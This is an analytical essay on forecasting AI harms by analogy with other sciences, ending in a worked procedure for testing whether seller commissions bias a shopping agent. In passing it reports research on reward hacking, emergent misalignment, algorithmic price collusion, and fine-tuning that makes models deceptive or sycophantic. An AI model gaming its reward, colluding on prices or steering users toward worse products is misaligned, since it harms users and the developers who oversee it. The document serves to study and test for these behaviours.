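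Four of the forecasts came only partly true. AI has made disinformation cheaper, but nobody has shown that it changes more votes as a result. AI systems can find security flaws in software, but Weidinger and colleagues also feared that models would work out military or business secrets, and there seems to be no public case of that. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a tool for monitoring social media, which the operators said would report on protests to the Chinese authorities. It is not known whether anybody suffered as a result. Users do confide in chatbots, as the Danish student did when he gave ChatGPT his diary, but the fear was that companies would design chatbots to draw out and exploit such information.

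The three unmeasurable risks would be hard to detect even if they were common. An employer who used a model to guess an applicant's religion or health would have no reason to tell anyone. The effect of AI on the global labour market remains uncertain, according to the Irish Examiner's *Seven takeaways from the latest artificial intelligence safety report*. Weidinger and colleagues were also worried about new text that replaces a writer's work without breaching copyright, which they treated separately from the copying that writers have sued AI companies over. Nobody knows how many readers of such text would otherwise have paid the writer.

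Another scorer could easily reach different verdicts on some of these forecasts. Over-reliance is the most doubtful of the three that occurred, because Weidinger and colleagues expected users to trust chatbots for seeming human. In one experiment, doctors given the same wrong advice did about as badly whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert, so the cause may be trust in general. A strict scorer would demote that forecast and count two of the ten as having occurred, while a lenient one would promote all four partial verdicts and count seven.

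Neither scorer would find a false alarm, but this is weak evidence of the researchers' skill. They wrote that these harms "may" happen and gave no rates or dates, so their entries are as hard to refute as Østergaard's editorial. They also left out any risk that depended on abilities several years away, which removed the entries most likely to fail. Their 21 entries do not cover reward hacking, price collusion or emergent misalignment.

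Whether a forecast is judged to have held depends more on how visible the harm is than on which science predicted it. Journalists can report fraud, malware and invented court decisions as events, but not a gradual fall in writers' incomes. Hoffmann warns that the AI Incident Database, the main public collection of such events, relies on journalism and therefore over-represents whatever attracts attention. Some harms, such as the effect on education of over-reliance on AI, rarely appear as incidents.

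Larger comparisons suggest that experts' lists are a poor guide to which harms are common. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared 869 incidents in the same database with the risks that developers and researchers had named. Malicious use and misinformation made up the largest share of incidents, but developers and researchers had both paid them too little attention. The subjects that researchers stressed, such as governance and threats to human agency, accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed more than 700 incidents and found that misinformation was the most common problem in chatbots, at over a third of cases. Weidinger and colleagues gave these harms more attention than most, with 7 of their 21 entries on malicious use or misinformation. But they had marked the three on misinformation as already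 observed, so those were not forecasts.

### The seven cases compared

The seven cases have more detailed evidence than the 2021 list, and their outcomes are more varied.

| Source field | Mechanism behind the forecast | Precision | Outcome | Evidence on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatry | Chatbots seem human and are hard to understand | A group and a harm, no rate or date | Probably a hit, though flattery explains it better | Weak: case reports and two searches of hospital records |
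| Economics of incentives | Rewarding a measure harms whatever it leaves out | Clear conditions, no date or form | Hit | Strong for the behaviour, thinner for harm to users |
| Aviation psychology | People lose attention and practice when a machine does the work | Three separate harms, no sizes | Hit for missed errors and for learners, disputed for experts, barely tested for sudden failure | Randomised trials, except on experts' skills |
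| Competition economics | Fear of retaliation keeps prices high | Four scenarios, no market, size or date | Hit in simulations, harm to customers uncertain | Strong simulations, one good field study |
| Political communication | Limited attention and firm loyalties blunt false content | Modest effects at most, in rich democracies | Correct dismissal on elections so far, but missed how well chatbots persuade | Good on persuasion, poor on votes |
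| Sociology of science | Written instructions leave out hand skill | No rate | Correct dismissal for 2025 models, reason disputed | One randomised trial, too small to rule out a doubling |
| Evolution and psychology | Training can instil goals that nobody intended | No date or measure | Sharp left turn cannot be scored, emergent misalignment a miss | Many experiments on emergent misalignment |

Most of these forecasts got the direction at least partly right, but almost none predicted how large the effect would be. Forecasters did give numbers for the biology trial, but they overestimated how many novices would succeed.

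### Five explanations and their counterexamples

The table is a weak test of whether mechanism transfer does better than surface analogy, as one would expect, because almost every forecast in it claims a shared cause. The comparison with evolution produced the least useful forecasts and, if Pope is right, is also the closest to a surface analogy. But the alarm about AI and elections had a causal story too, and the harm has not appeared. A shared cause may therefore help only when there is evidence for every link in the causal chain, and the elections story did not have that.

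Forecasts about how people react may be more reliable than forecasts about what training does inside a model, since people change slowly and scientists have studied them for longer, but the evidence is mixed. Aviation psychology and the failure to foresee emergent misalignment both fit this idea. The economics of incentives does not, because it predicted the behaviour of models, and described them better than it described METR's human testers. Rao and colleagues also suggest that experts overlook malicious use because it depends on human behaviour, which is hard to predict.

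Agreement within the source field doesn't reliably separate the forecasts that held from those that failed, because specialists can agree on a mechanism without knowing how fast it works. Economists broadly accept that a strong reward distorts whatever it leaves out, and the forecast based on this held. Specialists disagreed about price collusion, and its effect on customers is still uncertain. But psychologists have long agreed that skills fade without practice, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did not measurably lose theirs.

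Stating boundary conditions helped the economists, whose theory specifies when a bonus does damage. Østergaard stated hardly any and was probably right anyway. Simon, Altay and Mercier stated one, about the kind of country their evidence came from, but they took for granted a condition that mattered more for persuasion, that political messages have to compete for people's attention.

The last explanation, that forecasts hold if the technology changes little before they are tested, fits only some of the cases. Slow learning was an obstacle to price collusion until language models removed it. But Bainbridge wrote about industrial plants in 1983, and her worries about people who supervise machines apply well to chatbots. Pope's claim that a narrow lesson would mostly have narrow effects came into doubt in under two years, although fine-tuning had hardly changed. Hoffmann finds that harm has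 so far been only weakly related to how capable a system is, which may be why some old forecasts survive. Her evidence includes many simple systems built for one purpose, so the finding may not hold for the most advanced models.

Seven cases chosen with their outcomes known could not establish a rule even if one of these explanations had no counterexample. Suppose that each forecast simply held or failed, and that a worthless explanation has an even chance of fitting each case. It would fit at least six of the seven with probability $8/128$, or about 6%. Anyone who tries five independent worthless explanations has a chance of

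$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{8}{128}\right)^5 \approx 28\%$$

of finding at least one that fits that well. The real danger is greater, because most of the outcomes are mixed and it is tempting to score them in favour of the explanation one already likes.

### When an analogy supports its conclusion

Philosophers have approached the problem from the other end, by asking what a good analogy needs before anyone knows the outcome. Mary Hesse pictured an analogy as two columns, one for each domain, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Horizontal relations are similarities between the columns. Vertical relations connect features within one column, such as having a moon and supporting life in Reid's argument about the planets. In 1966 she proposed three requirements:

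- the two domains share observable similarities;
- the vertical relations in the source are causal, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of cause could operate in the target;
- nobody has shown that the target lacks an essential property or cause found in the source.

Reid's argument meets the first requirement but not the second. Pope appeals to the third in objecting to the evolution analogy, arguing that AI training lacks what caused the sudden jump in human abilities.

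Hesse's requirements would have ruled out some correct forecasts. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with electricity in the laboratory, including its colour, its crooked path and its ability to melt metals. Metal points attracted electricity, so he suggested that they would attract lightning too. He was right, although he knew of no causal connection between the twelve properties and the attraction. He also wrote "Let the experiment be made", and suggesting experiments is probably the best use for an analogy of this kind.

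Paul Bartha's more recent account allows for such cases. He asks for a clear connection in the source between the known similarities and the predicted feature, which he calls prior association. This connection can be a cause, a strong correlation or a mathematical proof. He also asks for potential for generalisation, which means the target has no critical difference from the source. A difference is critical only if it affects something the connection depends on. For example, among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that the cube has the largest volume among boxes with a given surface area. Bartha would identify the assumptions used in the proof for rectangles and check whether each has a counterpart in three dimensions, rather than count the ways boxes resemble rectangles.

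The same exercise works quite well on the seven cases. A language model, unlike a worker, has no income to worry about, but this isn't critical because Holmstrom and Milgrom's strongest result does not depend on the worker disliking risk.

The election alarm failed Bartha's test on prior association. Nobody had established that human-made false stories change many votes, so there was no firm connection to carry over to AI. A careful reader could have seen this in 2023 without knowing anything about language models. Schwalbe's doubts about price collusion were harder to fault in advance. His evidence from experiments with people was sound, but software can practise for far longer than people can, and it took an experiment to show that this difference was critical.

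Textbooks on reasoning also say that an analogy is more plausible when its conclusion is weaker. This would explain much of the apparent success of the 2021 list and of Østergaard's editorial. A forecast that something might happen to somebody easily turns out right, but it gives a developer very little to act on.

John Norton, another philosopher, doubts that any general rule for analogies will work. He thinks that facts specific to each case justify the inference. Galileo saw points of light on the moon just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight and concluded that they were mountain peaks, because on Earth the sun lights the peaks first. His conclusion was justified because light and shadow work the same way in both places. If Norton is right, we should expect all five explanations to have counterexamples. But his view offers little help when nobody yet knows which facts the two cases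 share, as is usual with a new AI behaviour.

### Which stages to compare

Hesse and Bartha both rely on the forecaster to notice when the target lacks something important. This leads back to the extrapolator's circle, because noticing such a gap takes knowledge of the target. Some researchers assume that a result carries over unless they know of a reason it should not. Trott points out that this makes a forecast easier to justify the less the forecaster knows.

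Steel proposed comparing only the stages likely to differ. The most useful of these is a late stage that every effect must pass through to reach the outcome. If the effect reaches that stage in the target, earlier differences evidently did not stop it.

This helps to explain why some tests of AI were more informative than others. Language models helped novices a great deal with biology problems at a computer, but planning is an early stage. Someone still has to carry out the plan in a laboratory, and AI made no clear difference there. False stories have to reach voters before they can change votes, and the sceptics had examined that stage. Calvano's simulations of price collusion were so informative because they tested whether a rival punishes a price cut, which is the stage to check for collusion.

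Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, argues that Steel's method is much weaker for forecasts than for explanations. The aflatoxin case needed an explanation: people had already eaten contaminated food and developed liver cancer, and scientists wanted to know whether the cause was aflatoxin or hepatitis B, which was common in the same populations. A forecast concerns a cause that has not yet operated in the target and an effect nobody has seen there. Khosrowi's example is a plan to give out free bed nets against malaria. The nets work only if people hang them over their beds, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Data from a region that has never had nets cannot show what its residents would do with them.

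He suggests testing as much of the chain as possible, for instance by exposing local mosquitoes to the insecticide and asking residents how they would use the nets. Their answers may be unreliable, but they are better than no evidence. An AI developer is in a slightly better position because the model exists before its release and anyone with access can observe its replies. But the replies come early in the chain. Predicting whether a user will believe them, act on them or stop taking medication requires evidence from psychiatry or psychology.

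Khosrowi also gives a reason why the direction of an effect transfers more easily than its size. Two populations can differ in their circumstances, in how much those circumstances matter, and in whether the causal link exists at all. In a simple version of his model, the size of an effect is

$$b + gW,$$

where $b$ is the basic effect, $W$ is a circumstance that changes it and $g$ is how much that circumstance matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that wrong advice from an AI lowers accuracy by 2 percentage points plus 3 for every other task a person is doing. In a laboratory where people do four other tasks, the loss is 14 points. In an office where they do one, it is 5. If each extra task costs office workers only 1 point, the loss is 3. The direction is the same every time, but someone who carried the laboratory figure over to the office would be wrong by a factor of nearly five.

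A new technology can also change the system that a forecast describes. Trott retells Steel's example of a Malaysian village where a government irrigation project let farmers grow two rice crops a year instead of one. At first nearly everyone gained, including poor villagers who worked for wages. But landowners now had to clear one crop quickly to plant the next, so they rented combine harvesters instead of hiring labourers. This hurt wages and weakened the custom of holding feasts and paying bonuses to keep labourers loyal. An economist who understood the village perfectly before the project could still have made the wrong forecast. The sceptics about AI and elections will face the same problem if chatbots change how people get their news.

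## A procedure for using other sciences before release

Toxicologists, engineers and professional forecasters all have ways of reasoning about harms that nobody has seen yet. A developer could combine their methods into a procedure with seven steps:

1. Describe the behaviour by its causes.
2. Search several sciences for evidence about those causes, including sciences likely to disagree.
3. List the similarities and differences between source and target.
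4. Write a dated prediction with a probability and boundary conditions.
5. Design the cheapest test that could refute it.
6. Decide what each possible result would change.
7. Run the test, then record and score the result.

There is evidence for several of these steps, but nobody appears to have tested them together.

Suppose a company plans to release a personal agent that shops for users. Some sellers pay the company a commission. In the agent's instructions, the company lists these sellers so that the agent can answer questions about them, and tells it to stay helpful. The company wants to know whether the commissions will lead the agent to buy worse products for users.

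### Finding the causes

An analyst can't tell which science to consult from a concern as vague as "the agent might be biased." Engineers have two methods for making such a concern more specific. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, the analyst names the losses to prevent and maps who controls what. Here the loss is that a user overpays or gets the wrong product. The company controls the agent through training and instructions, the agent controls the purchase, and the marketplace controls what the agent sees.

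The analyst then asks how each action could be unsafe. The agent could buy something it shouldn't, fail to buy something it should, buy at the wrong time (for example, before it has seen the full price), or let a subscription run too long. Finally, the analyst works out what could lead to each of these.

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) starts from the parts of a system and lists how each can fail, what would follow and how anyone would notice. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt it to AI by looking for failures at four levels: technical components, the agent's cycle of acting and checking, its conduct, and the network and governance around it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No part seems to have failed on its own, so a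 list of how each part can fail could miss the problem. Leveson designed STPA to find failures of this kind.

She reports that the Electric Power Research Institute once compared several methods on a nuclear plant design, and that only STPA found the cause of a real accident the analysts had not heard about. This is a single comparison, reported by the method's inventor. The engineers who built the plant also knew far more about its parts than anyone knows about the inside of a language model.

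The analysis suggests at least three causes of a bad purchase by the shopping agent. The instructions mention commissions, training may have rewarded completed sales, and the marketplace may display some products more prominently. Each cause needs different evidence and a different fix, and the company is asking about the instructions.

### Searching sciences that disagree

Useful evidence may be in papers that never mention AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) describes how Don Swanson connected two separate literatures in 1986, one on the effects of fish oil on the blood and the other on Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of blood flow to the fingers. Both discussed the thickness of blood, so Swanson suggested that fish oil might help. A small trial in 1989 found that it helped patients who had the condition on its own, but not those who had it because of another disease.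 The developer can use the same method by searching for the intermediate cause, which in the developer's case is "commission" or "conflict of interest", instead of "AI agent".

Some programmes bring in the scientists themselves. In 2022, PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems) began a summer fellowship that pairs researchers from fields such as evolutionary biology, neuroscience and economics with mentors in AI alignment. This helps because few people know both what current models do and what a distant field has found. But the fellows mostly produce research ideas, which are closer to generative analogies than to forecasts, and nobody seems to have measured how often their warnings came true.

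Searching for research on commissions quickly turns up evidence of harm. The economists Santosh Anagol, Shawn Cole and Shayak Sarkar sent people posing as customers to life insurance agents in India. The agents overwhelmingly recommended policies that were worse for the customer and paid a high commission. When a new rule made them disclose the commission on one product, they recommended other high-commission products that had no disclosure requirement. In the Boston area, Panle Jia Barwick, Parag Pathak and Maisy Wong found that homes offering the buyer's agent a lower commission were 5% less likely to sell and took 12% longer to sell.

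Jon Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 studies of defaults, the options people get if they do nothing. Making an option the default shifted choices towards it by 0.68 standard deviations on average, though the effect varied widely and was sometimes absent.

The company should also look for reasons to expect no harm. Economists who study reputation would point out that a business loses by cheating customers it needs to return. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general-purpose assistant comparing several brands has no reason to favour one merchant's revenue, and that merchants who want a salesperson need a separate agent with an openly commercial role. Looking for a second and third analogy takes little time, and in Green and Armstrong's test the experts who had more than one were more accurate.

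### Comparing the broker with the agent

Toxicologists often have to judge the hazard of a chemical that nobody has tested. In a method called read-across, they choose similar chemicals that have been tested, explain why the hazard should be the same, and check that any data on the new chemical fit the pattern. The explanation matters because a small difference in structure can greatly change the hazard. Hexane damages nerves because the body converts it into a toxic compound. Pentane and heptane each differ from hexane by one carbon atom in the chain, but they are far less harmful to nerves.

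There is reasonable evidence that read-across works. In 2018 Thomas Luechtefeld and colleagues automated a simple version, and the average of its accuracy on hazardous chemicals and its accuracy on harmless ones was 70% to 80%. The chemicals had known results and close neighbours in a large database. AI researchers have no such database. Even for chemicals, regulators often reject read-across because the explanation is too weak.

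A read-across from brokers to the shopping agent might look like this:

| Feature | Human broker | Shopping agent | Could it change the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gains from the commission | Yes | No, unless training rewarded revenue | Yes, it could remove the effect |
| Knows more than the customer | Usually | Usually | No, the two are alike |
| Fears for its own reputation | Often | No, although the company does | Perhaps, by removing a restraint |
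| Number of customers | Dozens or hundreds | Possibly millions | It changes the total harm, not the direction |

The top row contains what Bartha would call a critical difference. Brokers steer customers because they earn money by doing so, and the agent earns none. The evidence would transfer much better to an agent that the company had rewarded for revenue during training. The remaining way this agent could come to steer customers is that its model was trained on a lot of text about salespeople and behaves like one when its instructions mention commissions.

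Toxicologists sometimes run the same small test on both chemicals to check that they are comparable. The company could similarly give its agent the scripts that the mystery shoppers used in India.

### Putting a number on it

The AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt calls each kind of evidence about future systems an "anchor". In *Thought experiments provide a third anchor* (2022) and other posts, he argues for using several anchors, as successful forecasters do. His rough weights in *Anchor Weights for ML* are 4 for current machine-learning systems, 3 for complex systems such as ecosystems and organisations, and 2 for thought experiments. He gives single examples less weight than broad classes, so evolution gets 0.5, the economy 0.4, humans 0.3 and corporations 0.2.

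He gives current systems only part of the weight because, as *More Is Different for AI* argues, some important failures of future systems will not exist in any present one. The weights are one person's judgement, and he says the right ones depend on the question. A commenter fairly objected that the weights mean little without a specific question. For example, evidence about humans deserves a low weight when the question is what a model will do, but a high one when it is how users will react.

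Current systems provide some direct evidence about the shopping agent. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) tested an assistant that asked a simulated shopper one question, after which a separate model used the answer to recommend one of two products. When the assistant was told that the platform would benefit from one product but that it should remain helpful, none of the 40 recommendations changed. When it was told to ask about the sponsored product's strength and leave out its rival's, the share of sponsored recommendations rose from 40% to 70%. The company's instructions to the shopping agent are much closer to the first set.

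People can be steered in a similar way. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) reports two experiments with 2,012 participants. According to Li's summary, an AI that actively promoted randomly chosen e-books got far more people to pick them than ordinary search placement did.

The company can now estimate a probability. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose one in five candidate harms of this kind turns out to be real, which gives odds of 0.25. The research on brokers might double the odds. That is towards the low end of the range of likelihood ratios for broad findings in animals, because of the critical difference. Li's null result might multiply them by 0.75, since it comes from a small artificial test. The result is

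$$0.25 \times 2 \times 0.75 = 0.375,$$

or a probability of $0.375/1.375 \approx 27\%$. The multiplication assumes that the two pieces of evidence are independent, and another forecaster could defend anything from perhaps 15% to 45%. Writing down the ratios at least shows where they disagree. The company then records its forecast:

> This illustrative forecast was recorded on 10 December 2026. In a test ending by 31 January 2027, the agent will buy a worse, commission-paying product at least 5 percentage points more often when its instructions list the commissions than when they do not. The forecast probability is 27%. The forecast applies only if nobody has trained the agent on revenue, the instructions do not tell it to favour any seller, and the shop looks the same in both versions.

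A bad choice by the agent harms nobody if the user spots it, so the company also needs to forecast whether users will do so. Research on defaults suggests that most people will accept a basket somebody has already filled. For example, the company might give a 70% probability that, by the same date, at least 80% of 300 test users will approve a basket containing the worse product, even with a link to the alternatives beside it.

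### Asking a language model for forecasts

Language models have become good at predicting how people behave in experiments. *Large Language Models Can Predict Results of Social Science Experiments*, a 2026 *Nature* paper led by Ashwini Ashokkumar, used GPT-4 to simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. Its predictions were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts, including for studies unpublished when its training data ended. But GPT-4 overestimated the effects, by a factor of about two according to the economist Steve Bickley. Combining its forecasts with human ones gave better results than either alone.

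Newer models are better at predicting the size of effects. For *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), the economist Eva Vivalt gave six models the plans for economics experiments and compared their forecasts with results released later. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra had an average squared error of 0.021 (measuring effects in standard deviations), compared with 0.040 for always predicting no effect and 0.035 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. For five of the six models, the 80% ranges contained the result between 75% and 83% of the time. Vivalt could match only about a tenth of the original questions closely enough to a published result, and well-documented experiments may be the easiest to forecast.

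Models are much worse at predicting what happens in AI research. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (Wen, Si and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models could predict which of two research ideas would perform better on standard tests. Models such as o3 did no better than guessing. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, GPT-4.1 was right 77% of the time, but only 63.6% on a small set of unpublished projects.

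In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked AI models a question closer to a developer's needs: would fine-tuning a given model on given data make it more deceptive, sycophantic or otherwise misaligned? On a test set with equal numbers of yes and no answers, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 48.8% of the time and Claude Fable 5 51.0%.

A more structured method reached 69.7%. An AI agent read the training data, and a model rated how consistently and how broadly the data encouraged misbehaviour. A simple statistical formula then combined these ratings with the base rate of each problem and the model's behaviour before training. The misalignment tests were multiple-choice, so the method may do less well on open conversations. Still, breaking the question into parts and starting from a base rate helped far more than using a stronger model.

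The company can therefore take a language model's forecast about test users and their baskets fairly seriously, but should give little weight to its opinion on whether the agent will favour commissions. It should also be careful with the model's forecasts about boundary conditions, because these are claims about interactions, meaning cases where one circumstance changes the effect of another. *The AI interviewer* describes a study in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects in 154 psychology experiments but only 47% of the interactions.

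Models can also produce analogies that sound good but predict nothing. A developer who asks a model what ant colonies imply about shopping agents will get an answer, probably a well-written one, whether or not the comparison holds. Bickley cites Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett's warning about "illusions of understanding", in which fluent output leads people to overestimate how much anyone has understood.

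Forecasters can check the analogy by asking a model to argue that the broker research implies harm and, in a separate conversation, that it implies none. If an economist finds both arguments equally convincing, the analogy should not change the forecast. Forecasters can also replace the broker research with research from an irrelevant field and see whether the model sounds less confident. Both checks take only minutes, but nobody seems to have tested either. Someone also has to open the studies the model cites and confirm that they exist.

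### The test and the decision

*CAVEAT* (2026) is a good model for the test. Li, Epperson and colleagues built nine imitation marketplaces. Every task has exactly one product that meets all the user's requirements and is best on every stated preference, so nobody has to guess what the user would have wanted. Agents did each task in two versions of the shop with the same products and prices, one plain and one that used sales techniques such as sponsored placement, late extra charges and preselected add-ons. Agents from five model families bought the best product 78.6% of the time in the plain shop and 17.3% of the time in the shop with sales techniques.

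The company could use the plain shop for both versions and change only the sentences about commissions. It would choose the commission-paying products at random from those that are not the best buy. Suppose it sets 700 tasks, runs each once per version, and finds that the agent buys one of these products in 10% of the runs without the list. If the list made no difference, a gap of 5 percentage points or more would appear by chance in about one test in a thousand. If the true gap were 10 points, the company would see a gap of less than 5 points, and so miss the effect, in about one test in 250.

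The *CAVEAT* results also suggest that the company is worrying about the wrong cause. For GPT-5.6 Sol at a low reasoning setting, sponsored placement alone cut the share of best purchases from 100% to 63%, while preselected add-ons cut it by at most 10 percentage points. Research on human defaults would have suggested that the add-ons were the main cause. In another experiment, moving one inferior product into a sponsored slot raised purchases of it from 0 to 48 out of 60. The agent had looked at that product in 45 of the 60 runs before the move, so the slot changed how the agent judged it as well as whether the agent saw it. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found that agents penalised products for a "Sponsored" label, so a prominent position and a label seem to have opposite effects.

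The company doesn't need a forecast from another science when it has evidence this direct. It should fix this problem first. A partial remedy is to make the agent settle the user's goal before browsing and check its decision before buying, which raised the share of Sol's purchases that were the best available from 0% to 80% in a shop with more than 2,000 products.

Before running its own test, the company writes down what it will do with the result. These thresholds are illustrative too:

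| Increase in worse, commission-paying purchases | Action |
|---|---|
| Under 2 points | Release, and repeat the test whenever the model changes |
| 2 to 5 points | Run 2,000 more tasks, because a gap this small could be chance |
| 5 points or more | Remove the commissions from the instructions and pass the same test before release |

These commitments could go in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, divide such a case into claims, evidence, and arguments that connect them. They accept analogy as a kind of reasoning, alongside deduction and statistics. In the company's safety case, the claim would be that commissions do not affect what the agent buys, and the test results would be the evidence. The broker research gives a reason to test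 the claim but cannot show that it is true. Lee and colleagues also warn that an outside supplier may update a model without notice, after which the old test results may no longer apply.

A safety case is no protection if the people writing it have already decided on the answer. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, but the official inquiry found that the people preparing it had already assumed the aircraft was safe. Fixing the thresholds in advance makes that kind of reasoning harder, though a company can still ignore its own table.

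Recording the prediction in advance seems to change what people report. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin examined 55 large trials of ways to prevent or treat heart disease, all funded by the US government. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 reported a benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register that outcome in advance, only 2 did. Treatments and comparison groups also changed, so registration may not explain the whole drop.

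The company can score the forecast with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 27% scores 0.07 if the commission effect fails to appear and 0.53 if it appears, while someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single score is almost no evidence of accuracy, so the company should wait until it has several dozen before judging its own forecasting.

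### Cost, unfamiliar experts and too many warnings

The commission test can fit the schedule of a developer who releases a new model every few months, because its 1,400 runs could go in parallel overnight. At an invented price of $1 each, they would cost $1,400. Building the shops would cost more, but Li and colleagues have published theirs. Harms that develop slowly in people, such as loss of skill, are harder to test because no release schedule allows for a year-long trial. For those, the developer can keep a random group of users on the old version and record a forecast before comparing the groups.

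Experts from other sciences often don't know how AI systems behave, and the virologists' forecasts for the biology trial were the least accurate. But knowing the systems doesn't guarantee accuracy. When Wen and colleagues asked 25 AI researchers to predict results in their own specialities, the majority verdict was right 48.9% of the time, about the same as chance. It therefore makes sense for the outside expert to supply the mechanism and its boundary conditions, and for the developer to supply transcripts of what the model does. The two then estimate the probability together from a base rate.

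The most serious practical objection is that the search will produce more warnings than anyone can test. Kristian Hammond, who directs a centre for AI safety at Northwestern University, complains in CASMI's *Suite of Approaches That Can Be Applied to Uncover Possible Harm* that companies use "we can't anticipate everything" as a reason not to look at all. He suggests, among other things, changing one assumption about the business and seeing how the harm changes. If users paid the shopping company a subscription and sellers paid nothing, the worry about commissions would disappear but the worry about sponsored placement would remain. This exercise takes a few minutes and shows which warnings share a cause.

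The remaining warnings need ranking. Engineers who use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) traditionally rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings to get a score. This score can mislead, because a fatal but rare failure (10 × 2 × 2) gets the same 40 points as a trivial but common one (2 × 10 × 2). In 2019 the car industry's main handbook replaced the score with a table that puts severity first. A developer could also rank warnings by severity first, and prioritise tests whose results would change the release.

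Suppose the search produces 40 warnings and the company has time to test ten. It can still give each of the other 30 a probability and a date, which takes a few minutes per warning, and check each one on its date. If six of them turn out to be real, the company will have an estimate of its own base rate, which could replace the invented figure of one in five in its next forecast.
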